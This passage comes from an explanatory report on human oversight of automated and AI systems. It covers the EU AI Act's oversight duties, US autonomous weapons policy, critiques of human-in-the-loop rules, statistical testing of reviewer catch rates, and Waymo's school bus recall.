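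| Power to stop the system | Provide ways to override the output, and a stop that leaves the system in a safe state | Give those people authority, and suspend use if the system may present a risk |
| No penalty for a justified stop | None stated | Provide "necessary support", which is not defined |

Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A stricter rule applies when a deployer uses AI to identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this rule for police and border control.

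Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", so a court could find that a stop button nobody could press in time doesn't satisfy it. The provider could remove the doubt by publishing how long an operator has to press the button and the response times it measured.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for concentrating on the provider and on awareness of automation bias. The bias also depends on workplace conditions that the deployer controls, including how many cases a reviewer has to get through. The trial of physicians who had taken a course on AI suggests that awareness alone is a weak protection. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to draw on research into how people work with AI.

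Another complaint is that the Act does not define the overseer's job. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, objects that nobody specifies who the person in the loop is, and that companies often choose someone they already employ. Article 26 does leave deployers free to organise their own staff. That is sensible for a law covering both hospitals and waterworks, but it lets a company assign oversight to someone with a full workload and claim compliance.

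### The dates that now apply

Neither article is binding yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as AI safety components in water or electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
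| AI in products listed in Annex I, Section A, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in products listed in Annex I, Section B, such as cars, aircraft and now machinery | Not directly, as each sector has its own rules |
| High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly |
| Such older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

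Under the exemption for older systems, a company that sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives companies a reason not to improve a poor oversight screen.

When duties move into sector rules, some can be left out, as with machinery. By August 2028, the Commission must add safety requirements to the machinery law that reflect several articles, including Article 14 but not Article 26. A manufacturer would have to design a robot so that people can oversee it, but the factory's duty to assign trained people with authority would have to come from other laws, such as those on workplace safety.

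Until then, the Act's main general rule on competence is the duty to support "AI literacy" among staff, which already applies. Since the July amendments, companies no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Civil liability may have an effect sooner. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which covers software. If a product is so complex that a victim would struggle to prove what went wrong, the victim may have to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer then has to rebut that claim.

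### US policy on autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not cover military systems. The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the phrase "human in the loop", and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

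Under the directive, human judgement can come earlier, when a commander decides where, when and against what to use the weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), senior officials must review most autonomous weapons both before development and before use in the field, although the department can waive the review for an urgent military need. Operators must also have an understandable display and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

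The flexible wording is practical because a ship's crew under missile attack has less time for human judgement than a commander planning a strike on a city. But "appropriate" sets no minimum that an outsider could check, and public statements make the requirement even less clear. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement, apparently from the Pentagon, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is wrong if being in the loop means approving each attack. The statement also places responsibility for lawful use on the operator and the chain of command. This would create a moral crumple zone if the operator had no means to check a target.

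A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, and there is no public sign of a new text. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a member of Congress had questioned whether the "compressed" timetable left enough time to analyse the risks. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, which does not make them law.

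Much of the debate is about definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for tighter ones, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. CSIS wants the Pentagon's policy to treat the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Covering the whole kill chain would matter more for oversight, because if software proposes the targets and a person approves each one, the missile may need little autonomy but the approval may still be hasty or poorly informed.

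### Green's case against oversight rules

In 2022, Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials could overrule it, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that all of them rest on the untested assumption that people can do the oversight expected of them, and that the evidence suggests they generally cannot.

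On this view, an oversight rule can do harm by making a flawed system seem acceptable. Suppose an agency would reject a system that errs in 5% of cases but accept one that errs in 1%. It adds a reviewer, assumes the reviewer will catch 90% of the errors, and approves the system because it expects a 0.5% error rate. If the reviewer catches only 20%, the error rate is 4%, not counting any correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overrides, and the agency has approved a system it would otherwise have rejected. The reviewer may also take the blame for the errors that get through.

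Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine that case, and a democratic body would have to approve it before the agency could use the system.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it combines oversight with other safeguards. Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and risk management. Demanding proof that oversight works could also delay systems that are safer than current practice, and nobody can prove in advance that a person will handle an unforeseen event.

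The first reply is weaker than it looks, because a provider that expects a person to catch the remaining errors has less reason to remove them. The point about delay is stronger, though a limited trial can produce evidence while keeping the harm small. Green wrote about government decisions, such as those on benefits and sentencing, but safety engineers already follow a similar principle in the nuclear 30-minute rule and in the conditions for counting an alarm response as a layer of protection.

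### Crootof, Kaminski and Price on saying what the person is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price agree that lawmakers add people too casually, but they give more weight to the purpose of adding them. In a passage that EDPS quotes, they write that combining a person with a machine can foster "the worst of both worlds", in which people slow the machine down and the machine stops them from making informed decisions.

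They propose that the law state which of nine roles the person has and regulate the person and the machine as one system. The roles call for different arrangements. A person who is there to correct errors needs evidence independent of the machine, and a regulator can measure what share of errors they catch. Protecting a patient's dignity instead takes time to listen and explain, and that measure would reveal little about how well someone does it. A role can also exist mainly so that somebody can be held accountable. Stating this openly would make it harder to pass off a moral crumple zone as a safety measure.

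One objection to the proposal is that a clear job description does not make the job possible. A law could make a supervisor responsible for correcting errors and still leave them two seconds per case. Another objection is that supervisors are most valuable when they do something nobody wrote down. The proposal partly addresses both, because regulating the whole system would include workload and displays, and one of the nine roles is to provide resilience when something unexpected happens.

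Lawmakers could also be too specific. Htin builds on the nine roles and proposes that a high-stakes "black box" without uncertainty displays and saliency maps (a kind of heat map) should count as a breach of duty. Yet heat maps gave clinicians little protection from a biased model. A law that required heat maps would make hospitals pay for a weak safeguard and might protect the hospitals from liability when it failed. Lawmakers could instead require a result, such as a minimum catch rate for dangerous errors, which would leave designers free to find a better safeguard.

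### The case for keeping human oversight

EDPS accepts most of these criticisms but still considers human oversight necessary. A person watching a system in use can step in before its output takes effect, whereas an audit may find the error only after someone has been harmed. EDPS therefore wants organisations to give operators real authority and design the system to support them. It also warns organisations against using the operators' presence to deflect accountability.

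The best-known example in favour is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computers reported incoming US missiles in 1983. Keating recounts that Petrov judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. The system showed only five missiles, far fewer than he expected in a real first strike, and ground radar did not confirm them. He had some independent evidence, a few minutes, technical knowledge and the power to hold back the report. The fifth condition was weaker, since Petrov later said his superiors had reprimanded him for his record-keeping that night.

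One success doesn't show how often a person in that position would decide correctly. Keating contrasts that success with reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified people as bombing targets in Gaza and was reportedly wrong up to 10% of the time. The magazine's sources described spending about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military said its analysts had to check targets independently. If the sources are right, the reviewers could reject a target but didn't have the time or evidence to know when they should.

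Green and the supporters of oversight disagree more about what to do before there is enough evidence than about people. If deployment can safely be delayed, as with a system that decides on benefits, Green's demand for proof first is reasonable. If the system is already running and switching it off is dangerous, as on a power grid, the operator should keep the authority to intervene while engineers measure how much it helps.

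### Dividing the duties

Htin recommends the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose an AI tool's display hides a known weakness. The developer should be liable if it could fix the display once for $2 million, while 500 hospitals would each have to spend $40,000 a year on extra checks, or $20 million a year in total. If the weakness comes from one hospital's badly calibrated scanner, that hospital should be liable because it can fix the problem more cheaply.

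Under this principle, the developer bears more responsibility than the supervisor for most design faults, because a supervisor can usually correct only one case at a time. The principle works badly if the party best placed to act doesn't know about the problem, so deployers have to report failures and near misses to the developer and the regulator. More than one party can be fully responsible, as Uber could have been for its design and the operator for watching a show.

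| Role | What it can detect | What it can change | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Design faults, and error patterns across tests and customers | The automation, its displays, its limits and its fallback state | Foreseeable failures, and any claim that a supervisor can catch them |
| Deploying organisation | Local drift, overload, near misses and fading skills | Staffing, training, workload, penalties, and whether to use the system | Whether supervisors have all five conditions |
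| Supervisor | Signs of trouble in the case or process in front of them | The current action, by approving, overriding or stopping it | Reasonable use of the information, time and authority they had |
| Regulator | Failures that recur across companies, and gaps in their evidence | Rules, approvals, recalls and fines | Whether its rules require proof that oversight works |

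## Testing people and automation together, and watching them in use

To show that oversight works, the person and the machine have to be tested together, because their separate scores don't determine how well they will do as a pair. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of cases and a doctor in 90%, and they never err on the same case. In 100 cases they disagree on 15. The pair can score anywhere from 85%, which is worse than either alone, to 100%, depending on how many of those disagreements the doctor settles correctly.

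### Two ways to define success

Schlicker and colleagues, who ran the heart-sound experiment, propose counting oversight as successful if the person and machine together do either better than the machine alone or no worse than the person alone.

How well a person and a machine should perform together depends on who would do the job if they weren't paired. If the machine could do it safely and legally alone, the pair should outperform the machine. Otherwise, the owner is paying for a person who doesn't improve the results and may make them worse. If a person would do the job anyway, the pair should do at least as well as that person. For example, a hospital that buys AI to save its doctors time only needs them to perform as well with it as without it, provided it does save time.

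Doing better than a malfunctioning machine is too easy a test for the person working with it. In the heart-sound experiment, the doctors did better than an AI that was wrong every time, but worse than they would have done without it. A designer who expects a person to catch malfunctions should therefore compare how well the person performs with the faulty machine and alone, even if the machine normally works well enough to run by itself.

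Showing that a pair does "no worse" takes a lot of data, because a small study can miss a real difference. The tester has to decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable. Suppose doctors alone miss 10% of dangerous cases, and the hospital will accept up to 12% with AI. If the AI actually makes no difference, the hospital needs about 2,800 dangerous cases read with AI and 2,800 read without it to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate rises by less than two percentage points. Having the same doctors read the same cases both ways can reduce the number of cases needed.

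The comparison should also cover what happens after the decision. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommend comparing existing care, from scan to treatment, with the same care plus AI. They describe ThyNet, a system that scored 0.922 at separating cancerous thyroid lumps from harmless ones, compared with 0.839 for radiologists, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But its developers only simulated the reduction in biopsies, so the study doesn't show that any patient avoided one.

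### Running the test

A hospital testing an AI that flags brain bleeds on CT scans should make the test resemble a bad day at work rather than a demonstration.

| Condition | What the hospital does | What an easier test could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic workload | Staff read scans at their usual pace, with phone calls and other duties | The time people need to return to the task |
| Ordinary staff | The hospital picks people from the rota, including the night shift | Mistakes that volunteers and project experts rarely make |
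| Inserted faults | Software changes some of the AI's outputs without telling the reader | Errors that people catch only when they expect them |
| Loss of the automation | The AI goes offline in the middle of a shift | Faded skills and missing procedures |
| Several failures at once | The AI goes offline while patient records are slow to load and a colleague is away | Plans that can cope with only one problem |

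Workload matters because people usually have other things to do. Saghafian and colleagues cite a review of automated driving in which drivers often needed about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking over. Combined failures are also important because one fault can set off many alarms. Boeing's simulator tests of the 737 MAX left out those alarms.

The inserted faults should vary. The AI might miss a bleed, flag a healthy brain, fail on scans from one machine, or show the previous patient's result. Staff should know that the hospital runs such tests, but not when it runs them or which faults to expect. The hospital can use old scans, or have a second doctor check every altered case before it affects treatment. For a power grid or an aircraft, most of this testing has to happen in a simulator.

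### What to record

For each case, the tester should record the person's first judgement, the machine's output, the final decision and the time taken. Suppose the hospital inserts 60 faults, so the AI is wrong in all 60 cases:

| First judgement | Final decision | Cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 38 | The reader resisted the wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | The reader gave up a correct judgement |
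| Wrong | Right | 1 | The reader looked again and found the error |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9 | The reader would have erred without the AI |

Readers missed 21 cases in their final decisions, but in 12 of them the reader was right before seeing the AI's answer. Sending disagreements to an independent second reader would address those 12 more directly than more training in reading scans, which the hospital might choose if it saw only the final decisions.

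Asking people for a first judgement changes the job, so another group should work in the normal order. Some sessions should also run without the AI, because working with a failing AI may affect even the first judgement. The tester should count a correct decision as a miss if the times show that it came too late to help.

### How many faults are enough

If staff catch every inserted fault, their true miss rate could still be above zero. With 95% confidence, its upper limit is:

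upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of faults)

For 60 faults with no misses, the limit is 4.9%. A good shortcut is to divide three by the number of faults.

| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |
| 0.01% or more | About 30,000 |

One miss raises the number of inserted faults needed to show a miss rate below 5% from 59 to 93, and two misses raise it to 124. A plant that inserts one fault a week would need more than a year to test 60 faults and over 57 years to test 2,995, so this kind of testing can't demonstrate a very low miss rate.

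The calculation also assumes that the results are independent. If six people each face ten faults, a careful person may catch all ten and a careless one may miss several. The 60 results then contain less information than 60 results from 60 people:

effective number = faults ÷ (1 + (faults per person − 1) × correlation)

If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 60 faults provide about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 4.9% to about 13%.

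### What human reliability analysis adds

Engineers in nuclear power and similar industries use human reliability analysis for situations they can't test. An analyst breaks a job into steps, identifies how each could go wrong and whether anyone could recover from the error, and estimates the probability of failure.

SPAR-H, a method Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to estimate human error, starts with a 1% chance of error in diagnosing a problem and 0.1% in carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies these by factors for conditions such as time, stress and the quality of the displays. High stress and a moderately complex problem each double the chance of error, so together they raise the chance of a wrong diagnosis to 4%. A misleading display multiplies that by 50, which would give an impossible 200%, so the method applies a correction that brings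 the result to 67%. Even if that figure is rough, it shows that the designer should fix the display before trying to reduce stress.

The analysis also allows for people making the same mistake, as when a colleague checks a diagnosis on the same misleading screen.

Estimates of how likely people are to make errors are very uncertain. In the International HRA Empirical Study, analysts predicted how nuclear crews would perform in a Norwegian research simulator, and their estimates for the same action could differ by a factor of ten or more. The multipliers used in these estimates rely heavily on expert judgement and experience with conventional control rooms, so they are an even weaker guide to how people will supervise AI.

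A designer can still use such an estimate by treating it as a range. Suppose the 4% could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, so the operator fails between 0.4% and 40% of the time. In the earlier pressure vessel example, where pressure rises dangerously once in ten years and the trip fails one time in 100, that means one accident every 2,500 to 250,000 years. If the target is one in 10,000 years, the designer can't tell from the analysis alone whether the plant meets it. But 60 independent tests without a miss would suggest a failure rate of at most about 5%, or one accident every 20,000 years, which meets the target if the tests were realistic.

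### Europe's approach to AI in aviation

The European aviation regulator, EASA, classifies AI in a scheme that runs from simple assistance to systems that work without a crew. Its summary for a September conference (EASA, 2026) describes four levels, which differ from those used for cars. The last column here adds what a test with people would need to find out.

| Level | What the AI does | What to test |
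|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Whether anyone has started to base decisions on it |
| 1 | Assists people with information, analysis or decisions | Whether they notice wrong advice |
| 2 | Cooperates or collaborates with people, and decides or acts by itself under their oversight | Whether they can follow it and override it in time |
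| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Whether it is safe when nobody intervenes |

EASA accepts that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and whether the test evidence covers both, as well as edge cases. Regulators should also ask how the company will detect falling performance after release.

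The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the AI. Under EASA's approach, a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. This exemption is reasonable when an engineer recalculates a result by another method. It would become a loophole if approval by a tired reviewer who passes nearly everything also counted as verification, so a regulator should ask for measurements of what share of errors the reviewer catches.

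Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes a cockpit assistant from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. The company says the pilot remains the decision-maker, but only a test in which the assistant gives wrong recommendations can show whether pilots use that authority to reject them.

The scheme is unfinished. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September. A further proposal will adapt the specifications to individual parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft of the third issue of its AI concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, which includes operations in which the user is remote or absent.

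### Separating the task from its oversight

The framework that Gaube and colleagues published in March 2026 applies beyond aviation. It separates the task layer, where people use AI to do a job, from the oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. In the CT example, reading the scan belongs to the task layer and catching the AI's errors belongs to the oversight layer. A radiologist may do both, but the hospital has to plan time and training for each. Oversight itself can have several layers:

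| Oversight | Who might do it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist checking one patient's result | Correct the result before it causes harm |
| Systemic | A developer or safety officer watching trends | Retrain the AI or change how staff use it |
| Compliance | An officer checking legal and contractual duties | Require the hospital or vendor to act |

The framework helps explain why a test failed. Monitoring can fail because the right information was missing, or because the person didn't notice it or misread it. A louder alarm would help only when the person didn't notice the information. Intervention can fail because the person lacked the authority or skill to act, or because no workable action was available.

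Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template can expose such a gap on paper, but the researchers did not measure whether using it prevents harm.

### What to measure in use

Conditions change after release, so the owner has to keep measuring. Each of the usual measures has more than one possible explanation:

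| Measure | Possible sign of trouble | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | A fall, because people have stopped checking | The AI has improved |
| Response time | Much faster approvals | Staff have become more skilled |
| Near misses | More errors caught at the last moment | Staff report them more readily |
| Differences between sites | Lower accuracy at one site | That site has harder cases |

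A falling override rate is especially easy to misread. Suppose an AI errs in 5% of cases, and reviewers catch 60% of its errors and wrongly override 2% of its correct outputs. A year later, the override rate has almost halved. Either the AI's error rate has fallen to 1%, or the reviewers now catch only 32% of errors and make half as many false overrides:

| Per 1,000 cases | At first | If the AI improved | If reviewers stopped checking carefully |
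|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 49 | 26 | 26 |
| AI errors that nobody caught | 20 | 4 | 34 |

The override rate is the same in both cases, but in one the reviewers let through more than eight times as many errors. The owner can tell the cases apart by having independent experts check a random sample of the AI's outputs, which measures its error rate, and by inserting faults, which measures the reviewers' catch rate. Rewarding staff for a low override rate would make the measure useless, because they could reach the target by approving everything.

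Accuracy can also differ between sites from the first day. Li and Wang describe a test of one AI on scanner images and smartphone photographs of the same 100 slides of thyroid cells. The AI's score, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen cancerous slide above a harmless one, was 0.978 on the scanner images but 0.895 on the photographs. It therefore ranked 2.2% of pairs wrongly with the scanner and 10.5% with the smartphone. Training the AI on images with varied colours raised the smartphone score to 0.960. With only 100 slides these figures are imprecise, but they show why a clinic that uses phones shouldn't rely on test results from a scanner.

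### Triggers for reducing autonomy

Monitoring protects people only if a bad result leads to action. The owner should decide in advance what result will restrict the automation, who can impose the restriction, and what evidence will lift it. The hospital with the CT system might start with these triggers:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Staff catch fewer than 60% of inserted faults in a quarter | A second doctor checks scans the AI calls clear |
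| Two similar near misses at one site in a month | That site stops using the AI until someone finds the cause |
| A site installs a new scanner | The AI's results stay hidden from staff until tests on that scanner are complete |

The owner can reduce autonomy by limiting where or when the automation runs, rather than by giving the work to a person, who may be out of practice. In spring 2026, Waymo tightened its weather limits because its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA (2026) lists this as an interim remedy, used while the company developed a permanent one. Waymo also restricted freeway driving after problems that included some in construction zones. According to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026), the company began updating the software on 16 June and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June.

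Restrictions cost money and inconvenience users, and an overly sensitive trigger will impose them after a run of bad luck. They are easiest to justify when they are narrow and the possible harm is severe.

### Did Waymo's school bus fix work?

A repair needs checking in use as much as the original system does. In August 2025, Waymo released software that predicted other road users' behaviour in a new way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus. An older feature, designed to keep cars out of the way of buses, then made the car drive on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update, so testing each part separately could easily have missed the problem.

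| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | The first known case occurs, which Waymo finds through its own monitoring |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report |
| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a fix that it has tested |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files the recall report |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces a query into whether the fix worked |

NHTSA opened its first investigation on the basis of one incident. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), investigators reasoned that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so similar incidents had probably happened already.

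Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it had a fix. Waymo refused to suspend service around schools and said it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Pausing during those hours would have restricted service only narrowly while Waymo gathered evidence that the fix worked on the road.

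The new query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the fix had no effect. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If the cars had committed 10 violations at 20,000 stopped buses before the fix and 15 at 100,000 afterwards, most violations would have come after the fix even though the rate per stopped bus had fallen by 70%.

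Investigators also need to know the cause of each violation. The remote agent's wrong answer in Austin in January 2026, for example, was not the fault the recall described. If the remaining violations have other causes, the fix may have worked as designed but been too narrow. NHTSA plans to determine the causes and assess the remedy.

St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. This is weak evidence because schools were closed for part of that time and a violation doesn't always lead to a citation, as the first known case didn't. A count of every stopped bus the cars met would be much more informative. By the earlier shortcut, about 30,000 encounters without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below one in 10,000. If 3,000 cars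 each met one stopped bus a week, the fleet would reach 30,000 encounters in ten weeks of school.
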